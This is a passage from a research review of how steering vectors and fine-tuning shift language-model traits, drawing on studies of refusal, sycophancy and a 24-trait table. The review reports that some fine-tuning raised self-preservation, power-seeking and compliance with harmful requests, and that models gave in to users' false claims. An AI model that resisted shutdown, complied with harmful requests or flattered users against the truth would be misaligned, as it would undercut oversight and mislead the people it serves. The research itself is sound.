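The figures above come from steering vectors that passed a filter. The researchers ran the models on everyday requests, with and without steering, and compared the next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They discarded any combination of layer and strength with an average divergence above 0.1. This limit is fairly loose, since a shift from a 50–50 choice between two tokens to roughly 70–30 would just pass.

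Steering refusal and hallucination was more effective without the filter, but the side effects often more than doubled. The filter reduced side effects even though it checked only ordinary requests and none of the traits in the benchmark.

Siu and colleagues also tried a gate, which steers only if the prompt's activations resemble a reference vector closely enough. The results differed by target:

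| Target | Effect on the target | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | About as strong as without the filter | About as small as with the filter |
| Hallucination | Usually the strongest of the three settings | Slightly larger than with the filter |
| Bias | Worse than the other settings | The gate often opened on the wrong prompts |

The gate failed for bias because prompts about bias look much like ordinary requests. Even a well-placed gate only controls how often a model is steered. If steering moves trait B by 10 points and the gate opens on 5% of prompts, B moves by 0.5 points on average, but by 10 on the prompts that open the gate. Even with gating, one attempt to steer hallucination in Llama made the model more biased, worse at moral judgment and more willing to answer harmful requests.

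### Why perpendicular directions can still interfere

Steering trait A can change trait B even if their steering directions, v_A and v_B, are made perpendicular, which is a common idea for preventing side effects. Moving along v_A then leaves the model's position along v_B unchanged, but the level of trait B depends on how the later layers respond to the whole state.

Let g_B, the sensitivity of trait B, list how fast the level of B rises with each number in the state. For a small push of strength α along v_A, the side effect is approximately

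ΔT_B ≈ α g_B · v_A

The formula doesn't contain v_B at all. Suppose that v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and that the sensitivities are g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (0.5, 1). With α = 1, the changes are:

| Push | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Steer A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steer B | 0 | 1 |

Steering A moves B by 0.5, while steering B leaves A unmoved.

The table of side effects was symmetric for small training steps because training pushes each trait along its own gradient. Steering along the sensitivities would also be symmetric, since g_A · g_B is 0.5 in either order. But steering vectors are usually computed as the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples, which need not match how the later layers respond.

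To raise A without changing B, researchers need a direction perpendicular to g_B. One such direction is (1, −0.5), which raises A by 1 and changes B by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though it is not perpendicular to v_B. The approximation also becomes less reliable as α grows, because the later layers are not linear.

### Steering the Big Five personality traits

Psychologists most often describe human personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two models up and down on each trait, using one vector per trait. They tried the original vectors and five ways of reducing the overlap between them, the strictest of which made all five vectors exactly perpendicular.

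A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. A vector's effect on a trait is the difference in rating between steering up and steering down, so the largest possible effect is 4. The table averages the published results over the five target traits, using the absolute values of the side effects.

| Model | Vectors | Effect on target | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
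| Llama-3-8B | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

In both models, some other trait moved about as far as the target trait did. Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. It also made the text less fluent. For extraversion, fluency was 3.8 when steering up and 3.6 when steering down, compared with 4.9 and 4.3 for the original vectors in an earlier study. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that removing the overlap also removed something the model needs to write well.

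The side effects may be smaller than they look, because one judge rated all five traits and a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Steering openness up also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, but a judge might give those ratings if the answers had only become more pleasant. Many effects were also close to the limit of the scale, where differences between vectors are hard to see. Still, as the sensitivities would lead us to expect, the experiment shows that perpendicular vectors do not ensure independent traits.

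Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, steer several personality traits at once. They use orthogonalization, which removes overlap between the steering vectors, to stop the changes from disrupting each other. This is a different task from keeping an unsteered trait unchanged.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, studied the same five traits in more models. In 13 models, they steered each trait up and down at ten evenly spaced strengths. For 96% of the 130 trends in target traits, a straight line explained at least 75% of the variation. This was true of only 56% of the 520 trends in other traits. A linear forecast therefore fits the target trait much better than the side effects.

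They summarize the side effects as "leakage", with values such as 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. They describe leakage as how much other traits move per unit of movement in the target, but their formula averages correlations. If the target rises steadily from 1 to 5 while another trait rises steadily from 3.0 to 3.1, the correlation is 1, although the side effect is tiny. The calculation also keeps only roughly straight trends, and any two of these have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Lower averages arise mainly when steering up and steering down give correlations of opposite sign, which cancel. This happens when a trait moves the same way in both cases, whereas the linear formula predicts opposite movements.

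The signs of the correlations are more informative. In people, conscientiousness and agreeableness tend to go with low neuroticism, and extraversion tends to go with openness. Blas and colleagues tested four such pairs in each model. They steered each trait in a pair in both directions, which gave four correlations, and the pair passed only if all four had the expected sign. Across all pairs and models, about 46% of the tests were passed, compared with about 6% if the signs were random. Agreeableness and conscientiousness passed in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness passed in only one, and no model passed on every pair.

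The researchers suggest that models may represent personality differently from people. But the two sets of results are not fully comparable, because the human figures describe which traits occur together in the same person, while steering measures how changing one trait affects another. Breeders met the same problem, because the correlation between two visible traits can differ, even in sign, from how one trait changes when breeders select for the other.

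### What overlap predicts

A single direction may be too simple to describe a behavior. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each behavior with a two-dimensional subspace, a plane that contains every combination of two directions. In preliminary tests, single directions had weaker effects and missed much of the overlap between behaviors.

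The main experiment compares refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, sexual, deceptive, in breach of copyright, and against other policies. These behaviors are much more alike than, say, refusal and honesty. All of them involve the same choice between refusing and complying, so their planes look similar at first. Sharma and colleagues therefore identified the two directions most closely correlated with that choice, which they call the decision subspace, and left them out when measuring how much the behaviors overlap:

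overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

The principal angles, θ₁ and θ₂, describe how two planes are tilted relative to each other. θ₁ is the smallest angle between a line in one plane and a line in the other, and θ₂ is the angle between the lines perpendicular to that pair within their respective planes. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines of these angles, so cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give an overlap of (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. It ranges from 0 for completely perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. The average overlap was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

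The researchers then disabled one behavior's plane at a time. They measured all five behaviors by the log-probability margin between refusing and complying.

| Model | Change in the target behavior | Average change in the others | Change with random planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

A change of 4 in this margin multiplies the odds of one choice over the other by about 55. The side effects were 91% to 96% as large as the effect on the target, so these interventions were hardly selective. Random planes had tiny effects, so the side effects didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

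Overlap helped identify pairs of behaviors that could affect each other, but it did not predict the size of the effect well. Effects were weak for some pairs with high overlap and strong for some with low overlap. In larger models, the correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, so overlap accounted for about 12% and 4% of the variation. Mistral-Small-24B, the sixth model, did not follow this trend.

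The angle between a behavior's plane and the decision subspace also helped explain the side effects. Disabling a behavior often affected the others more when this angle was small, especially in Llama and Gemma. Strong side effects occurred mainly when the two behaviors overlapped and the disabled one was also close to the decision subspace. In the earlier formula's terms, overlap compares two steering directions, and closeness to the decision subspace roughly indicates how sensitive the output is to a direction.

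Closeness can also help explain why effects were asymmetric, which overlap can't explain by itself because it is the same from A to B as from B to A. In Gemma-2-9B, disabling the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, while the reverse had little effect. Other models had different dominant behaviors. Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in sycophancy and in a separate set of harmful requests, though their strength varied by model.

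The method may weaken the link between overlap and side effects. The overlap score leaves out the decision subspace, but the intervention disabled each behavior's original plane, including any part within that subspace. Some of each side effect may therefore come from a component the score omits. The sample is also small, since five behaviors give only 20 ordered pairs per model, and measurements from neighboring layers are not independent. The researchers did not test whether overlap and closeness together could predict the effect for a new pair.

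### Is sycophancy one trait?

Some behaviors can be steered almost independently, including different kinds of sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated three behaviors. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who claims it is 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever answer follows. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so a wrong answer wasn't due to missing knowledge.

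In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 at layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The model seems to represent that it is agreeing before it represents whether the claim is true. Praise had a separate direction throughout.

Steering also separated the behaviors. The table gives the average change in the steered behavior across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two.

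| Target | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

In Qwen3-30B, the largest side effect was at most about 6% of the change in the target. Steering was less selective in Llama, where the figure was 29% for genuine agreement and 20% for praise. These side effects are still far smaller than those in the Big Five experiments.

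However, the test could not reveal some side effects. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering toward sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't increase genuine agreement, and steering against genuine agreement could barely reduce sycophantic agreement. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found similar limits in an audit of 53 traits in two models. In one model, steering toward hyperbole raised the hyperbole score by 42 points, but steering toward respectfulness lowered the respectfulness score by 2 because the model was already respectful by default. The outcome of steering two traits together depended on whether each trait was already a default.

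Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested harder questions, where Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in about half of its answers before steering, so steering could raise or lower the rate. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviors. This is less selective than on the simple questions, where the ratio was about 16, but the behaviors remained partly separate. In conversations where a user repeated a false belief over several turns, the vector for sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the vector for genuine agreement had almost no effect on when it gave in. But both vectors made the model change its position more often, and by similar amounts: 0.14 more times per conversation for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

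Sycophantic agreement may itself have several forms. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on matters of opinion. In each conversation, the model corrected the user or stayed neutral, and the user then objected. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations from one form and tested it on the other. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

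| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Classifier trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma appears to have almost the same direction for factual and opinion sycophancy, and the vector for either one steered both about equally well. Llama has two nearly perpendicular directions, but each vector still affected both forms. The vector for facts changed factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and the vector for opinions changed it by 11, or half as much. The vector for opinions changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the vector for facts changed it by 19, or about a third as much.

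The distinction was useful in practice for Llama. With one vector made from both kinds of example, Baez and colleagues could reduce sycophancy to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling too many answers. With two vectors at separate strengths, they could reduce it to 9% and 7%. The study covers only one model of each kind, and the two sets of conversations may have differed in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Still, whether sycophancy is one trait seems to depend on the model, and a vector made from mixed examples can obscure this by changing several forms at once.

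### A direction that steers may not be the usual cause

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behavior. In the two-number example, if the second number is always 3 in ordinary text, differences in trait B between ordinary answers must come from the first number. Adding (0, 1) would still raise B, because the later layers also respond to the second number.

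A direction can also reflect a trait well but barely steer it. Blas and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from models that answered "Yes" or "No" to statements about their own personality. The classifiers always separated the two groups perfectly. But in tests with open-ended answers, each of the four kinds of steering vector made from the classifiers had the strongest effect in at most about 2% of comparisons. Vectors made from the averages of full statements had the strongest effect in 89.5%.

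*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the directions along which activations varied most did not work for steering. In breeding, by contrast, a population responds most readily along the combination of traits with the most genetic variance. Breeders can only select from existing variation, while steering can move activations to values they never reach on their own.

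To find out what normally produces a behavior, researchers have to interfere with the model's computation, such as by resetting a direction to its usual value and checking whether the behavior disappears. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed directions, but then tested whether they could still detect and steer the other behaviors. This supports the claim that the behaviors can be steered separately, but is weaker evidence of how the model produces them without steering.

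If steering warmth also changes sycophancy, the two traits may be linked only along the direction that the researchers added. A prompt that asks for warmth may act through other directions, so it may not have the same side effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors.

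## Side effects measured across 24 traits

Most steering experiments cover only a few traits, and they don't show whether a prompt or training run with the same aim would have the same side effects. Hunter and colleagues targeted 24 traits, one at a time, and scored all 24 each time. They repeated this in three models with up to four methods. Their tables are the closest equivalent for language models so far to the G matrix that breeders use.

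### The traits and the methods

| Area | Traits |
|---|---|
| Character | Agreeableness, honesty-humility, cooperation, neuroticism, narcissism, spitefulness, punitiveness, sycophancy, risk affinity |
| Concern for others | Caring about the user, caring about animals |
| The model itself | Power-seeking, resource acquisition, self-preservation, claiming sentience, claiming superintelligence |
| Ethics | Utilitarian, deontological (based on rules), virtue ethics |
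| Thinking and taste | Certainty, expected-value reasoning, sticking to procedure, caring about aesthetics |
| Safety | Compliance with requests to harm a person or group |

Honesty-humility comes from research on human personality and combines sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. Certainty is how confidently the model states and defends its positions relative to the evidence, so a high score means overconfidence.

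To raise a trait, the researchers described it in a system prompt, put eight sample answers in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 sample answers, or used reinforcement learning with a judge's rating of the trait as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen models with one pass through the 50 answers in batches of eight, for a total of seven weight updates. One pass had no measurable effect on Nemotron, so they used three.

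A judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, rated the answers to at least 100 test questions per trait. Each side effect is the change in log-odds divided by the trait's typical spread. If that spread is 1.5, a side effect of 0.84 raises a rating from 50 to 78.

Of 240 attempts to raise a trait, Hunter and colleagues discarded 24 in which the trait rose by less than 0.2 units. Fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any model. It raised agreeableness and caring about the user only in the base model, perhaps because the other two models already scored high on both traits. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of training a chatbot to be warmer.

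The filter could leave in questions that measured two traits at once, because a model rewrote or replaced a question only if the question's high and low sample answers also differed strongly on more than one other trait.

Filtering can't produce an answer that shows only one trait. For example, a cooperative answer also has a tone and an attitude to authority, and fine-tuning teaches the model those too. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate side effects that arise inside the model from those already present in the training answers.

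Using one judge for every trait could also produce a halo effect. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers and ranked them very similarly to the first (a correlation of 0.92 overall and at least 0.69 for each trait). Quirks of a single judge are therefore an unlikely explanation, but both judges could share a bias, and the researchers compared the ratings with human judgment only in spot checks.

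### How large the side effects were

In the median run, the other 23 traits moved by an average of 0.27 times as much as the target. If the target rose by 2 units, each other trait typically moved about half a unit, up or down. Ignoring direction, the 23 side effects add up to about six times the change in the target. The median ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Stronger pushes had larger side effects, but the average side effect exceeded the change in the target in only three of 237 runs. The 237 runs include 21 fine-tuning runs that lowered a trait.

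The figure probably overstates the true side effects. It averages absolute values, so random errors add to it instead of canceling, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. Most of the noise in Kaplan's experiments came from the model's own variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. Only repeating the training would show how much the result varies from one training run to the next.

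Kaplan's results also suggest that the size of a side effect depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested it with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, the model's behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, and got worse only at 90%. Hunter and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same model, so some of the side effects in the 24-trait tables might likewise be invisible to users who leave it on.

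Fine-tuning for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2 units, averaged over the three models, the largest side effect for which Hunter and colleagues give a number. They show the rest of the row and column for certainty only as colors in heat maps for Qwen3.5-9B. Certainty was easy to raise, since no attempt failed with any method or model. It is also absent from their list of harmless targets that most strongly raised harmful traits, so fine-tuning for it probably didn't consistently raise power-seeking, spitefulness or any similar trait by more than about 0.56. That list doesn't cover side effects on sycophancy or honesty.

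### Harmless targets with harmful side effects

The list consists of side effects of fine-tuning that went in the same direction in all three models:

| Model trained for | Trait that rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
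| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

A model that claims to have feelings might understandably also object to being shut down, but the side effects of training for cooperation are harder to explain. This training made the model more punitive and lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each. A model that has learned to go along with other people's plans might go along with harmful ones too, but that doesn't explain why it became more punitive.

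Some of the largest results in a big table will be large by chance. Requiring a rise in all three models filters out some of these, but about one pair in eight would still pass if the true effects were zero. Chance is unlikely to explain an average rise of 1.10, but it may have inflated the smaller figures.

Other experiments have found links that are just as hard to guess from the names of the traits. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, researchers scored versions of an older model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, that had learned 11 different characters, including loving, sarcastic and deliberately misaligned ones. On the scale for misalignment, the sarcastic model gained 140 points over the original, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. (A gain of 120 points means a doubling of the underlying score.)

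Some links between traits are easier to understand. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximize its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its opponent and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as deciding how to split a sum of money.

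### Changes that happen whatever the target

Some side effects depend little on which trait is being changed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run made the model claim sentience more often (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99). Hunter and colleagues call this average shift drift. It is systematic, so researchers can use it to forecast side effects. Genetic drift, by contrast, is random change in the frequency of gene variants. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, genetic drift and mutation change the orientation of the genetic covariance matrix, G, in unpredictable ways.

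Drift makes the results for cooperation less surprising. If an average run already raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, training for cooperation may add only about 0.3. Caring about the user falls by 0.52, which is less than the drift in Qwen3.5-9B. This comparison is rough because the cooperation figures are averages over three models, while the drift figures come from one.

As a control, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral data sets, built in the same way but not aimed at any trait. Breeders similarly keep an unselected line under the same conditions, as the University of Minnesota did with its Holsteins. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted traits by about half the size of a typical side effect. Claims of sentience and compliance with harmful requests each rose by 0.15, and caring about the user fell by 0.34.

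The two estimates agree only partly, with a correlation of 0.46 between drift and the effect of neutral data across all traits and models. One reason may be that many of the 24 target traits are selfish or hostile. Training for narcissism or spitefulness could easily make a model care less about the user, so average concern for the user would fall across such runs even if fine-tuning itself had no effect. Answers that show a strong trait may also change the weights more than neutral ones do. The neutral runs are therefore a better guide to what any fine-tuning would do, while drift describes the average change in these experiments.

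Fine-tuning tended to move Qwen3.5-9B's traits toward their scores in its base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one. Some of this pattern could arise simply because a trait near the top of the scale can hardly rise, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for that. For neutral data it was 0.43. The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning partly undoing the assistant training, whatever the new examples teach.

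Results from other models are consistent with this. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, the original model already had the quality measured by the goodness scale from its earlier training, and training for any of the other ten characters lowered it, even when the character was loving. The experiments in *DataShield* (2026) suggest that what weakens is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than the ability to recognize them. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model was more inclined to comply, although its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as before.

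A return to the base model can't fully explain the common shift, because one also appeared when training started from a base model. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base for 24 traits and measured how each run shifted its activations. All the shifts had a component in the same direction, which accounted for about half the length of each, and even opposite traits did not produce opposite shifts.

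The training answers are one possible cause of the side effects. Language models wrote them, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its habits. Hunter and colleagues tested this, also on an earlier version of their data, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's traits shifted toward Qwen's with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, and the Nemotron result was no better than chance. Changing the source of the training answers may therefore change the side effects, even when the target trait stays the same.

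### Which forecasts work

Hunter and colleagues tested how well each forecasting method ranked the side effects of fine-tuning, from the largest fall to the largest rise. The last column of the table converts each rank correlation into how often the forecast would put two randomly chosen side effects in the right order, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

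| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| Drift (the average of the model's other fine-tuning runs) | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 (best versions) | 0.35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | 62% |
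| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 | 58% |
| The mirrored effect (B on A, to forecast A on B) | 0.18 | 56% |

The best way to predict side effects is to fine-tune a different, perhaps smaller, model on the same data and measure them there. The target model should show a broadly similar pattern, though about one comparison in four would still be wrong. This may overstate the method's accuracy, because all three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, and two of them are versions of the same model.

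A developer can write a system prompt and score the answers before training anything. This takes much less work than training and is a useful first check, but it can miss an important side effect. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared when the researchers prompted the model to be sarcastic instead of training it. The judges took the prompted answers for obvious irony. Sample answers in the prompt are less dependable than a description of the trait. They predicted the effects of fine-tuning well in the Qwen base model (0.67) but poorly in the finished one (0.16).

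Drift predicts side effects as well as a system prompt does, without using any information about the target. Developers can use it to identify traits to watch after any fine-tuning run, such as compliance with harmful requests in Qwen3.5-9B. They can't use it to judge which target is riskier, because its forecast is nearly the same for all of them. Its success also means that much of what the other methods predict may be drift, which the models could share, rather than specific links between traits.

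Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts after reading the definitions, questions, prompts and scoring rules, but not the results. The researchers tried ten sets of instructions, eight of which told it to rely on a particular theory of how models generalize. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly improved on using none. One of the best sets of instructions got the direction of the side effect right 64% of the time. The three tested models were right 60% of the time when they forecast their own changes, so they don't seem to have an advantage in forecasting themselves.

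Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, got better results on a different task. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but change an unrelated behavior. Machine learning researchers then read examples from 64 of the data sets and tried to identify a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the data may have helped, and recognizing one strong side effect is easier than ranking hundreds of mostly small ones. Larger models were not reliably better.

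Reinforcement learning has somewhat different side effects from fine-tuning, so a forecast for fine-tuning may not apply to it. The best predictor of its side effects was again the same training on other models (0.63), followed by the mirrored effect (0.56) and a system prompt (0.52).

### Human personality as a guide

In people, narcissism tends to go with a desire for power, and honest, humble people tend to be less spiteful. If models have learned these associations from human writing, the correlations in people should predict side effects. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects from a written summary of the psychological research, which covered 27 pairs of the 24 traits. The model described each trait by its position on six broad dimensions, such as empathy and rule-following, and predicted large side effects between traits with similar positions.

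The resulting correlation was 0.32, but it varied widely between traits. Forecasts were good for side effects on narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests (0.49 to 0.71). The correlation was −0.14 for self-preservation, which has no close human equivalent. None of the 27 pairs included certainty, and its forecast effect on agreeableness was about zero, while the measured effect was −2.2. Most forecasts for cooperation had the wrong sign. Human psychology is a reasonable starting point only for traits that psychologists have studied.

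Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, found that how closely trait correlations resemble those in people also varies by model. They prompted three models to adopt different personalities, gave them a standard questionnaire and compared the correlations between traits with those in people. The similarity was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The similarity between groups of people from different countries was 0.56, which is a realistic upper limit for a model.

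Feng and colleagues then divided each side effect by the change in the target trait and compared the result with the corresponding slope in 25,914 people. When a prompt lowered a trait, the side effects resembled the human pattern moderately well in all three models (a cosine of about 0.55). When a prompt raised a trait, the cosine was near zero or slightly negative. Hunter and colleagues mostly raised traits, which may partly explain why human correlations predicted so little, although a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior only weakly.

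### How the table differs from G

*Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines G in the Lande equation, Δz = Gβ, as a covariance matrix. G describes variation within a population and is symmetric, so for 24 traits it contains 24 variances and 276 different covariances. Hunter and colleagues' table records responses to interventions, and the effect of changing trait A on trait B can differ from the effect of changing B on A. The table therefore has 552 separate side effects, twice the number of covariances in G.

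Under fine-tuning, many pairs of traits affected each other very unequally. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, and training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. Animal breeders also see asymmetrical responses.

Some of this asymmetry arises because the target trait changed by unequal amounts and the scores are not divided by that change. The limits of the rating scale can also create an asymmetry, so the researchers excluded near-zero mirrored effects for traits already at one end of the scale. Even so, the mirrored effect predicted the side effects of fine-tuning with a correlation of only 0.18.

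The higher figure for reinforcement learning, 0.56, fits the argument from gradients, because rewarding a trait follows the trait's own gradient more closely than imitating sample answers does. In reinforcement learning the model also writes its own answers, so it can't pick up unrelated habits from another model's answers.

The difference matters for safety testing. With a symmetric table, a developer could train a copy of the model to be power-hungry and see which harmless traits changed, to learn which harmless targets might make a model power-hungry. This shortcut hardly works for fine-tuning, so the developer has to train models on the harmless targets and check whether they become power-hungry.

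Drift is a further difference. If breeders don't select at all, β is zero and the Lande equation predicts no change. A language model changes even when the training data has no target. A forecast in the same form would need an extra term,

ΔT = D + Rβ

where D is the drift in each trait, R is the table of side effects after subtracting drift, and β lists how strongly training pushes each trait. The equation also assumes that pushes add up, so that training for two traits together has the sum of their separate side effects. Hunter and colleagues pushed one trait at a time, which leaves this assumption untested.

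### Three groups of traits

The same experiments can also produce a symmetric table. Hunter and colleagues treated the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as a population and calculated how the traits varied together across it, much as a biologist would with animals. This table is closer in form to G, although the population consists of whatever versions the researchers chose to make.

They subtracted each method's average side effects, which removes drift, and applied factor analysis to 19 of the traits. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden scores that could explain why many measurements rise and fall together. Each trait has a loading on each factor, which here is roughly its correlation with that hidden score. Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

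| Factor | Traits with high loadings | Traits with negative loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) | |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), caring about animals (0.59) | Punitiveness (−0.68), spitefulness (−0.44), neuroticism (−0.43) |
| 3 | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), deontological ethics (0.75) | |

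Sycophancy belongs with narcissism and power-seeking in this analysis, although many people would expect it to be with agreeableness. The researchers left out certainty and four other traits because these don't correspond to human personality traits.

The factors were very similar in all three models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, each model's factors matched those of the other two at 0.92 or higher, compared with 0.58 for the best matches in shuffled data. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported three factors in the Qwen models and four in Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers included only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait. A halo effect could contribute to the second factor, which largely separates pleasant answers from unpleasant ones.

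The three factors summarize the side effects but leave out some of the most important ones. Self-preservation has a loading close to zero even on the factor that fits it best, so it varied almost independently of all three. Training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other harmful trait.

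## What raising confidence or warmth does to honesty, sycophancy and refusal

The experiments on 24 traits covered confidence and warmth only briefly, though fine-tuning for certainty sharply lowered agreeableness. Other researchers have studied these two traits in more depth, mostly using questions with known answers, so their results depend less on a judge model's ratings.

### Steering internal confidence

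A model that is unsure of an answer can decline to answer, or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal confidence controls this choice. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first stage, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice, rescaled to match actual accuracy. In the second stage, the models could also abstain. The researchers warned them in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

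| GPT-4o's answers | Abstaining not possible | Abstaining possible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Abstained | – | 56.6% |

GPT-4o's first-stage confidence predicted which questions it skipped in the second stage. An extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or wording, but it still left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect prediction).

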